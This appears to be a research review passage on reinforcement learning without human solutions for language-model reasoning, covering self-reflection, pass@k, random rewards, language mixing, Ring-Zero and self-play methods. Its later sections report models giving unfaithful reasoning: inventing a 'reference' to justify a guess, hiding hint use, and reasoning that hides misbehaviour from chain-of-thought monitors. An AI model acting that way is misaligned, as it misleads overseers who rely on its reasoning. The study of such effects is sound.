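DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's habit of stopping to reconsider as something that developed during reinforcement learning. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions in R1-Zero's template to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model before any reinforcement learning. They looked for self-reflection by searching the answers for a list of phrases such as "double-check" and "think again", and by having a language model judge the answers. They used both methods because each alone produced false positives.

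The base model's answers to a fair number of the questions already contained self-reflection. In one, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it wrote "Aha!", but to announce an idea, not to correct a mistake.

R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model. But on nearly half of the questions where it reflected in at least one of eight attempts, its answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

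Reflection could still be useful. A model may be more likely to reconsider when it has already gone wrong, which would put its reflective answers at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues also note that reflection could help during training by leading the model to try more approaches. Their first result, that R1-Zero did not have to invent self-reflection, matters more here.

### Where "wait" comes from

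In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They measured how often it appeared per 1,000 tokens in answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and considered it nearly absent if the rate was below 0.05.

They found 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models without the word. The nine base models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed nearly absent. The table gives some of these runs along with other kinds of training:

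| Model and training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, zero RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, zero RL | 16.9% → 76.0% | Under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner, from Qwen3-4B-Base, zero RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | Under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, supervised learning on R1's solutions | 35.8% → 89.5% | Under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
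| OLMo-3 7B, zero RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

OLMo-3 is especially useful because its developers published versions from every stage of its training. The word was nearly absent after the main pretraining. It became common during mid-training, a later stage of pretraining on selected data, which for OLMo-3 included reasoning text from other models. Zero RL then more than doubled how often the word appeared. Supervised learning on reasoning text from other models also introduced the word in 13 of 14 models that lacked it.

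Some of the accuracy gains are less impressive than they look. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH-500 when given the bare question, but none when given R1-Zero's template. A base model can start with a low score because the prompt doesn't suit it, and much of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from recovering an ability the model already had. Kou and colleagues reported a 59-point gain, but their final score of 76.0% is only 7 points above Liu and colleagues' 69.0%, although the two groups used different settings.

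#### The exception

General-Reasoner was the only run in which reinforcement learning made the word "wait" appear. Its base model wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model used it mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in Qwen3-4B-Base, whose pretraining included extra reasoning and synthetic text. The word remained nearly absent after their own zero-RL run from the same base model.

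A third run from that base suggests that the exception was not due to chance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained it on a different set of problems and tested it on AIME. Use of the word rose from 0.3 to 5.7 times per answer. Answers also doubled in length, so the increase per token was roughly tenfold, from about 0.09 to 0.88 uses per 1,000 tokens. The base model used the word more on AIME than on MATH-500, perhaps because AIME is harder. The training recipe and the problems therefore matter as well as the base model.

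Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "Wait". Kou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 prepared solutions to teach it to begin sentences with "Wait", which brought the rate to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word had disappeared and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, so the model didn't need the word to improve, at least with this recipe.

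#### What a word count can show

Counting how often a model writes "wait" can show when it picked up the word, but not whether it is checking its work, so Kou and colleagues also tested how OLMo-3 used it. They had the model continue partial solutions, some correct and some with an arithmetic error they had inserted. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote "wait" soon after 47.1% of the flawed solutions and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model had learned the word from its training text, and reinforcement learning made it a more sensitive signal of errors but also led to more false alarms.

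A panel of experts also labeled 60 sentences from OLMo-3. Their labels, weighted to represent all the model's sentences, showed the share that revised an earlier step rising from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. Labels from one language model used as a judge showed a fall, from 26.0% to 12.9%. The sample is small, but it suggests that revision itself increased along with the word, and that automatic judges can miss this.

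DeepSeek's curve, in which "wait" became common after about step 8,000, probably resembles OLMo-3's. DeepSeek-V3-Base could already write "wait" before reinforcement learning, so the curve shows only that R1-Zero came to use the word more often. DeepSeek has not released the intermediate versions of the model or the pretraining text that would show where the word came from. Kou and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning only on models of up to 32 billion weights, about a twentieth of R1-Zero's size.

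### Many attempts at the same problem

Even if reinforcement learning seldom creates a habit of speech, it could still teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Researchers disagree about whether it does this or only makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, an effect they call sharpening.

They usually test this by allowing many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each try,

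pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem in a test on each try, while its trained version always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one try per problem, the trained model leads by 70% to 5%. But the base model overtakes it at 24 tries, and with 64 tries it would be expected to solve about 96% of the problems at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁴).

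Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared zero-RL models with their base models on six sets of mathematics problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of tries. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. In a training run of the researchers' own, first-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell.

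Given enough tries, a model might reach the right answer to a math problem by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results showed the same pattern for programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

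They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers, and found them about as likely as the base model's own more typical answers. This test covered only two AIME problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions outperformed its base model however many tries each was given.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit for this kind of training. They give good evidence that reinforcement learning often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Their stronger claim, that the trained model's solutions were already in the base model, depends on how many tries one allows, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network likewise gave some probability to every legal move, yet training did more than sharpen its random play. A solution that would take the base model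 a trillion tries is new for all practical purposes. The claim is meaningful for these language models because the base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 tries, a number that a laboratory can feasibly run.

### Random rewards

If training mainly brings out abilities a model already has, even a poor reward might work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

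There are three competing explanations for the gains. The first is that the clipping rule, which limits each update, tends to strengthen what the model already does most, which here is reasoning in the style of computer code. The second is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it correctly filled in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The third is that strong models from any family gain, and that the clipping effect is too small to explain this.

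*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that when rewards are random, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. It also says its training data probably did not overlap with Qwen's, although Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from MATH.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) goes further and replaces the questions with random tokens. The researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 for 500 steps with rewards set by coin toss, once with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and once without. The two runs ended with very different accuracy. The researchers infer that the prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

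Liu and colleagues' experiment with templates makes the original result less surprising. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 50.6% of MATH-500 with its usual template and 69.0% without one, a gain of 18 points with no training. A large improvement on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

R1-Zero's results are harder to dismiss, because it also did well on the Chinese olympiad, held after the base model's training data ended, and its rewards depended on correct answers. But DeepSeek did not report a run with random rewards, so nobody knows how much of R1-Zero's improvement on older tests random rewards would have produced.

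### Longer training and the results of 2026

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that they tested models that had not trained for long enough, or on suitable problems. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation of why the length of training could matter. It finds that a trained model often stays close to a linear approximation of its base:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

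Here f is the network's output for input x, and θ₀ and θ are its weights before and after reinforcement learning. In this "lazy" state, the network reweights its existing features and hardly develops new ones. The researchers argue that prolonged training on unfamiliar tasks lets the model leave this state. They use this to explain why long runs in earlier experiments extended what a model could solve, particularly where the base model had done badly.

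*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the main obstacle to going beyond the base model: the model never solves the problems that most require new ways of reasoning, so it learns nothing from them. The paper proposes a curriculum, which orders problems so that success on some prepares the model for others. Discovery and sharpening may both occur in one run, and Ring-Zero's developers report that discovery came first in their later zero-RL model.

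Bangera and Gupta (2026) take the opposite view in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*. They followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on GSM8K. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Simple probes trained to detect reasoning mistakes from the network's internal activity worked about equally well at every stage.

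They interpret all this as sharpening, which is fair for the 94.5% of problems the base model could already solve. But coverage rose slightly here, whereas it fell in Yue and colleagues' experiments, and a slight rise is what a small amount of discovery would look like. This run is also a weak test of what reinforcement learning can do, because it raised first-try accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points.

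Zhang and colleagues tested sharpening more directly. If reinforcement learning only makes the base model's likely answers more likely, the same should be possible without training. They used a method that aims to sample whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. For two possible answers, this changes probabilities of 60% and 40% to about 84% and 16%. On the easier MATH-500, it raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. On AIME, it gave no consistent benefit, while reinforcement learning had raised first-try accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

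The base model then wrote the answers, but with the trained model's preferred token substituted wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at only about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%. A few changes can have a large effect because one early token can change everything after it. The base model could carry out nearly every step of the better solutions, but it often failed to choose the right step at a few important points.

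The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 tries, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. This supports Yue and colleagues' finding that training discards some useful variety. It also shows that first answers can improve without this loss, although the mixture has to run both models at every token.

In the models studied, pretraining supplied most of the individual steps, and reinforcement learning taught the models when to use them. Classifying this as either sharpening or discovery seems too simple. Whether a new combination of old steps counts as a new ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined. People also solve most mathematics problems by combining methods they have learned from others.

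### What "zero" meant

R1-Zero was "zero" only in that DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In its use of human examples, it was closer to the original AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero, because R1-Zero and the original AlphaGo both learned to predict what people had done before learning from their own attempts.

To separate the two contributions, researchers would have to change the pretraining text and keep the reinforcement learning the same. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which changes to the pretraining data altered the behaviour that reinforcement learning went on to amplify. Liu and colleagues ran a small version with Llama-3.2-3B and measured its average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems:

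| Extra pretraining | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| Mathematical web text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| Mathematical web text, then questions with answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The same kind of reinforcement learning added 3.5 percentage points to the original model's score and 20.6 to that of the model pretrained on the most mathematics. The second model's very low starting score probably reflects a poor match with the template. Pretraining text clearly affected how much the model gained, but the test covered only a single small model, and the extra pretraining added both more mathematics and a more suitable format.

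A better experiment would use a model like OLMo-3, whose developers have published its training stages. Researchers could make three copies of the version from before mid-training. The first would train on ordinary mathematical text without worked solutions, the second would also train on human solutions, and the third would add reasoning text from other models. All three would train on the same number of tokens and then go through the same long run of reinforcement learning, with a parallel run on random rewards. The researchers would measure pass@k before and after reinforcement learning, using problems written later than any of the training text.

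Removing mathematics from pretraining would be less informative. OLMo-3 solved about 0.1% of MATH-500 before mid-training. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts contains a correct answer less than 2% of the time, so reinforcement learning would rarely have a correct answer to reward. Its failure would confirm that the model needs some mathematical text to get started, but it wouldn't show how much a model with that start can discover for itself.

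## Readability of reasoning after reinforcement learning

R1-Zero learned to write from human text, but reinforcement learning made its solutions hard to read, and they sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The reward depended only on the final answer and the tags around the reasoning, so it did not favour clear prose.

### Why the wording can drift

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the problem, in which a model is asked how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model starts in English, works out that such a number must be a multiple of 60, switches to Chinese to look for multiples, and returns to English to answer 1. A solution written entirely in English would earn the same reward.

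GRPO, DeepSeek's training method, rewards or penalizes each solution as a whole. If a correct solution contains a switch to Chinese, training makes that switch more likely, whether or not the switch helped.

At first, the model reasons in something close to ordinary language because it was pretrained on human text. During reinforcement learning it learns only from solutions it has written itself. It would almost never write one in a private shorthand at this stage, so the shorthand would have little chance to earn a reward.

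Small changes can add up, though. Suppose that at some point in a solution the odds of switching to Chinese are 1 to 10,000, and that they double every 400 training steps. After 5,200 steps, half the length of R1-Zero's run, the odds are about 0.8 to 1. DeepSeek's penalty for departing from a reference version of the model couldn't prevent such gradual change, because the developers kept updating the reference. Guo and colleagues say they did this to balance exploration against stability.

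### The language-consistency reward

Guo and colleagues suggest that R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese because its base model had trained mostly on text in those two languages. This would explain which languages appeared, but not why the model switched between them in the middle of a solution.

For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

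If 900 of the 1,000 words in a solution to an English question are English, the language reward is 0.9 instead of 1.0. Even this small difference can matter in GRPO. Suppose all 16 solutions to a question are correct and have the right format, but half get a language reward of 1.0 and half get 0.9. The language rewards average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Without the language reward, as in R1-Zero, all 16 advantages would be zero.

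DeepSeek tested the language reward on a distilled model with 7 billion weights, which had learned from the same cold-start examples as R1. The reward kept the consistency of the model's language stable during reinforcement learning, whereas consistency kept declining without it. Accuracy in mathematics was about the same in both versions, while coding was slightly worse with the reward. DeepSeek shows only one training curve for each version, so the difference in coding could be due to chance. The developers accepted the slightly worse coding results because people prefer reasoning in one language.

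Reinforcement learning made the 7-billion-weight model mix languages more, even though the model had already learned from readable worked solutions.

### Whether mixing languages helps

Wang and colleagues studied language mixing in R1, in smaller models trained on R1's solutions, and in several models from Alibaba and Google. They tested the models on logic puzzles in six languages and exam questions in 15. A program identified the language of each line of reasoning, and the researchers measured mixing by entropy, which is zero when every line is in the same language.

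Models mostly reasoned in the language of the question when it was English or Chinese, but mixed languages more when it was Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese. One model reasoned in Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese when answering Arabic questions. Final answers were usually in the user's language, as one would expect if training rewards the answer and leaves the reasoning unconstrained. R1 mixed languages despite its reward for language consistency.

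Mixing also increased with difficulty. In a 70-billion-weight model trained on R1's solutions, the entropy was 0.11 for elementary mathematics, 0.32 for high-school mathematics and 0.39 for college mathematics. Some of this increase may come from the measurement, because the program often couldn't identify the language of lines that were mostly symbols. But mixing also generally increased with the difficulty of logic puzzles, which contain less notation than mathematics problems.

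To test whether the choice of language affects accuracy, the researchers restricted models' reasoning to chosen scripts. On Hindi puzzles, requiring the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms. Reasoning in Latin or Chinese script also improved accuracy on Arabic and Japanese puzzles. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, models did about as well when restricted to the question's own script as with no restriction, and worse when restricted to the wrong script. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing one.

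These results suggest that models benefit from reasoning in a language they know well, and that mixing languages is useful mainly because it lets them switch to one. They are less informative about English questions, where there was little mixing to prevent.

Other evidence on whether mixing languages helps is conflicting. DeepSeek's slight loss in coding suggests that it does, but Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on logic puzzles in which solutions without mixing were more accurate. That difference could arise even if mixing had no effect, because hard puzzles lead to both more mixing and more mistakes. The script experiment is better evidence because the researchers set the language themselves.

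Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the networks. They converted each layer's activity into its most likely token and found that these tokens were mostly in Latin script, even for Hindi questions, with Hindi script appearing only in the last layers. As puzzles became harder, the use of each script in the layers and in the written reasoning changed together. The mixing therefore seems to reflect how the model processes the question. The researchers did not test R1-Zero, so the study can't show whether skipping worked solutions makes mixing worse.

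### Ring-Zero and a trillion weights

In July 2026, researchers at Renmin University of China, Ant Group and Tsinghua University published a zero-RL model about one and a half times the size of R1-Zero. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that simply applying the usual method to larger models produced poorly organised, overly long solutions. The models also failed to adjust solution length to the difficulty of the problem.

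Experiments on a smaller version with 104 billion weights showed how these problems arise. When the format reward required only markers around the reasoning, the model added endless garbled text after its answer. The developers stopped this by giving credit only to solutions that ended properly. Solutions to easy questions also kept getting longer, even when the model already answered correctly. Doubling the maximum length from about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made the average solution nearly twice as long but hardly raised the reward.

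Training could also collapse. One program generated the solutions and another updated the weights. Rounding differences made them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and in one test these differences grew until training failed within about 800 steps. The developers fixed this by correcting for the mismatch and penalising departures from a reference version of the model, which they replaced every 400 steps, as DeepSeek had.

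The full training had four stages:

1. *Reinforcement learning from the base model.* Every token counted equally, so a solution with 10,000 tokens had ten times the influence of one with 1,000. This encouraged long reasoning. The developers raised the maximum length in steps from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000.
2. *Self-distillation.* The model from the first stage wrote several solutions to each question. The developers kept the shortest correct one and had the model remove the parts it judged redundant. They then trained the original base model to reproduce these shortened solutions.
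3. *More reinforcement learning.* The developers divided each solution's influence by its length and removed the penalty for departing from the reference.
4. *Three levels of effort.* The model learned to work within a short, medium or long limit, depending on an instruction.

In a test on the smaller version, dividing by length kept the average solution length flat. Liu and colleagues had blamed the same division for making wrong answers longer in other models. The effect evidently depends on other parts of the training, or differs between wrong answers and answers in general.

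The second stage is supervised learning on worked solutions that the model wrote and edited itself. This made its reasoning more readable without human examples, whereas people had rewritten some of R1's cold-start examples. Ring-Zero's developers still needed questions with known answers, and later in training they also used another language model to judge whether answers were correct.

Accuracy rose at each of the first three stages. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament:

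| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9% | – | – |
| Smaller version, first stage | 71.2% | 65.3% | 50.3% |
| Ring-Zero, first stage | 89.1% | 84.2% | 66.2% |
| Ring-Zero, after self-distillation | 92.3% | 88.1% | 71.2% |
| Ring-Zero, after more reinforcement learning | 93.5% | 92.5% | 78.1% |

In the final version, the lowest effort level used about 2,400 tokens per solution and scored 68.8% on AIME 2026, while the highest used about 20,800 and scored 91.4%. The best model in the researchers' comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 98.3%.

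#### Three tests of the reasoning text

Tang and colleagues tested the quality of the reasoning as well as the answers.

To test *comprehensibility*, the researchers had a language model compare Ring-Zero's solutions to 90 AIME problems with those of four other large models: GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-397B. It preferred Ring-Zero's solutions in most comparisons with each model. The researchers conclude that people would find these solutions easier to follow, but no people took part in the test.

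One of the paper's printed examples shows why human readers would be useful. A bride stands at a church entrance and receives ten red and ten white roses in random order. She takes a step forward for each red rose and a step back for each white one, and the problem is to find the probability that she enters the church. Ring-Zero's solution has neat numbered headings, but it starts from the claim that she must reach position +10. That would require the first ten roses to be red, which has a probability of 1 in 184,756. The solution ends with the correct answer of 10/11, the probability that she is ever at least one step forward. Good formatting can make such a contradiction easy to miss, although the printed excerpt leaves out several steps in which the model may have corrected itself.

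To test *reproducibility*, the researchers trained weaker models on 100,000 of Ring-Zero's solutions. Qwen2.5-32B reached 78.4%, compared with 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 samples collected for R1. A Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 74.5%, compared with 70.0% when trained on DeepSeek's samples. Clearer reasoning may have helped, but Ring-Zero is also better at mathematics than R1, so its solutions could be better training data for other reasons.

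They measured *efficiency* by counting tokens on the problems that all five models solved. Ring-Zero averaged 6,368, less than half as many as any other model.

These tests show that a model can write well-organised reasoning without human solutions, but the researchers did not report comprehensibility before and after self-distillation, so we can't tell which part of the training was responsible.

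#### Human habits without human solutions

Ring-Zero's reasoning contains informal remarks such as "brain fart", "wing it" and "nailed it", and some mild swearing. Tang and colleagues suspect these come from internet forums in the pretraining text. The model also divides solutions into numbered steps, compares approaches and checks its results, although the developers had asked it only to reason step by step. They had to give the smaller version an extra reward for structure and checking.

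They conclude that scale makes such help unnecessary. But the base model's pretraining text may have included formatted solutions written by people or other language models. OLMo-3 learned the word "wait" from such text, and numbered steps could have the same origin.

To see whether training taught the model to solve new problems, Tang and colleagues measured the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. This share rose early in training and then levelled off, while first-try accuracy kept rising. They call the first phase discovery and the second sharpening. The early rise is evidence that zero RL can extend what a model solves in practice, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that the share solved in many attempts fell during training. Some of the rise could come from learning the required format, though. Tang and colleagues describe the early gains as unlocking patterns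 dormant after pretraining, and believe that reinforcement learning can't supply mathematical ideas missing from the pretraining text.

### Readable reasoning and faithful reasoning

Readable reasoning is easy to follow. Faithful reasoning shows what actually led to the answer, and a text can be readable without being faithful.

In another Ring-Zero example, the model has to count the triangles in a 10×10 grid with one diagonal drawn across it. The correct answer is 110, because there are 11 × 11 pairs of one horizontal and one vertical line, and all but the 11 pairs that cross on the diagonal form a triangle with it. The model gives up and guesses 20, then supports the guess by writing that it "found a reference to a similar problem". That sentence is readable, but it can't be a true account of where the answer came from, because the paper describes no tool the model could have used to look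 anything up. Tang and colleagues use the example to show that the model guesses when it seems to be running out of space, since an unfinished solution earns nothing.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only correct answers ensures neither that the answer depends on the written reasoning nor that a reader can verify that reasoning. *TRACE* (2026) cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which models trained by reinforcement learning used hints to reach their answers but mentioned the hints less than half the time.

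Faithfulness matters for safety because developers read chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this method promising but imperfect. It asks developers to consider how their training decisions affect monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning text what the model is doing.

#### Rewarding the reasoning itself

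Developers might try to improve the reasoning by rewarding or penalising what it contains. But a penalty for discussing shortcuts could teach a model to stop mentioning them while still taking them. Someone reading only the reasoning would then wrongly think that the model's behaviour had improved.

While training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI accidentally graded their written reasoning. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough training pressure on written reasoning would do harm.

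DeepSeek's language-consistency reward also acts on the reasoning text. It scores which language the text is in, not its content, so it doesn't directly reward omissions. But DeepSeek's ablation measured only language consistency and accuracy, so it can't show whether the reward affected faithfulness.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not fully protect it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that reasoning can become less informative when the reward doesn't match what the developers want. It also points out that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes how it writes answers may also change how it writes reasoning.

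#### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

A model may also need to write less of its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this to pretraining. The study uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, and at 1/4 it is 4. Base models with lower perplexity were better at solving problems without a chain of thought, and some changes to the network's design also improved this ability.

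The study also measured how well models could control what their reasoning text contained. More control makes the text weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could both increase this control. But in March 2026, OpenAI had reported that control fell with more training after pretraining and with longer reasoning, but rose with model size. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore seems to depend on the models or the kind of training. The November researchers call both their measures imperfect, but expect reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

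In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. But by September 2026, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company's own tests showed that Astra's reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers also thought Astra reasoned less in visible text. Comparing released models can't isolate the cause, because they differ in both pretraining and later training.

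### How much comes from dropping human solutions

Training R1-Zero without worked solutions probably made its reasoning harder to read. Examples can teach a model to organise its reasoning for a reader, and DeepSeek chose R1's cold-start examples partly for this purpose. But DeepSeek also added the language reward, so the improvement from R1-Zero to R1 doesn't show how much the examples contributed.

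The drift seems to come mainly from reinforcement learning with a reward that doesn't depend on wording. The best evidence is DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, which was first trained on readable examples and still drifted until the developers rewarded consistency. But this is a single small model, and its examples were edited versions of R1-Zero's solutions, so human-written solutions might have delayed the drift.

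Much of the excess length comes from how training weights long solutions, and developers can change that weighting without adding human data. Shorter reasoning is easier to read, but it isn't always more informative. When Ring-Zero's developers removed repeated checks and circular arguments, they may also have removed some evidence of how the model reached its answers. Their three tests did not measure whether this happened.

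Scale has mixed effects. Ring-Zero organised its reasoning better than its smaller version did, but in OpenAI's experiments larger models had somewhat more control over what they wrote. Base models also get better at solving problems without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text. Adding human solutions back might make the written reasoning clearer, but it wouldn't make a model write down steps it no longer needs to write.

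## Models that set their own problems and plans to do without human text

R1-Zero still relied on people for most of its questions and their answers, whereas a Go program gets new positions and results from self-play. Since 2025, researchers have tried to do something similar with language models by having them write their own problems. This requires a way to check the model's answers and a reward for writing problems it can learn from.

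### One model that writes and solves puzzles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use the programming language Python to supply the answers. A single language model writes small programming puzzles and solves them. One round works like this:

1. The model reads some of its earlier puzzles and writes a new program with an input. For example, the program might sort a list, multiply the smallest number by the length of the list, the next by one less and so on, and add up the results. The input might be [4, 3, 2, 1].
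2. Python runs the program twice. The system rejects the puzzle if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Here the output is 20 both times, so 20 is the correct answer.
3. The model attempts the puzzle several times. If r is the share of correct attempts, the proposal earns 1 − r, or nothing if r is 0 or 1. With two correct attempts out of eight, it earns 0.75.
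4. Each correct solution earns 1. In some puzzles the model has to predict the output. In others it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that fits, or it sees several inputs and outputs and has to write the program.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the successful proposals and solutions more likely.

The only example the developers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

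Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised only on programs. Some of that rise may come from learning the answer format, as with other Qwen2.5 models.

The result was 1.8 percentage points above the best earlier zero-RL model of that size, which had trained on 57,000 human-prepared questions. But the earlier model started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhao and colleagues also started from that version, their model scored 46.8%, 1.8 points below the earlier one. With Llama-3.1-8B, training on self-made puzzles added 3.2 points, while training on human-prepared questions added 4.5. The puzzles were therefore a good substitute for human-prepared questions, but gave better results with only some starting models.

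The same approach works with other exact checkers. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) checks answers with software that solves optimisation problems, and its model beat most methods trained on expert data. Adding a small amount of human-prepared data improved the model further.

### Answers by majority vote

Python can't check the answer to a word problem. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore have the model vote. They make two copies of a base model: a Challenger, which writes mathematics questions, and a Solver, which answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger earns

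reward = 1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. A question earns 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven do, and nothing if all ten do. The Solver then trains on questions where between three and seven answers agreed.

Over three rounds of R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6% to 49.1%. Human answers still helped, and training on human-labelled problems after R-Zero gave a score about 2.4 points higher than training on those problems alone.

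### Tasks without a correct answer

A vote is no use for a letter of complaint, since no two drafts will match. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, have one model write a request together with a hint, and a second model, the Generator, answer with and without the hint. The first model's reward depends on how much less likely the hint makes the unaided answer:

δ = (1/T) Σ_{t=1}^{T} [log π(a_t | q, a_{<t}) − log π(a_t | q, h, a_{<t})]

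Here π is the probability the Generator assigns to each token a_t of its unaided answer, given the request q and the tokens before it, a_{<t}. T is the number of tokens and h is the hint. If every token has a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.4 with it, δ is log(0.5/0.4), or 0.22. The Generator then learns to prefer its hinted answers.

Because δ measures how much a hint changes an answer, not whether it improves it, a misleading hint could also score well. The mathematical guarantee depends on hinted answers usually being better. The gains were small, averaging 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.1 for a Llama model.

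*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model, the Judge, which scores the answers. The Solver gets a higher reward when its answers score well, and the Challenger gets a higher reward when they score badly. To keep improving the Judge, the researchers train it on pairs of answers, one of which they treat as better. They assume that the Solver's answer is better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer, and that an answer assembled from smaller subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt.

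They checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8, which picked the Solver's answer in 87.9% of the first round's pairs and about two-thirds of later ones. In the pairs with an assembled answer, it picked that answer only 21.1% of the time in the first round, so most of those early lessons were wrong. That share passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

The averages in this table cover different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful:

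| Method | What decides the reward | Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Running the program | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 |
| G-Zero | Effect of a hint | Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.0 | 35.4 |
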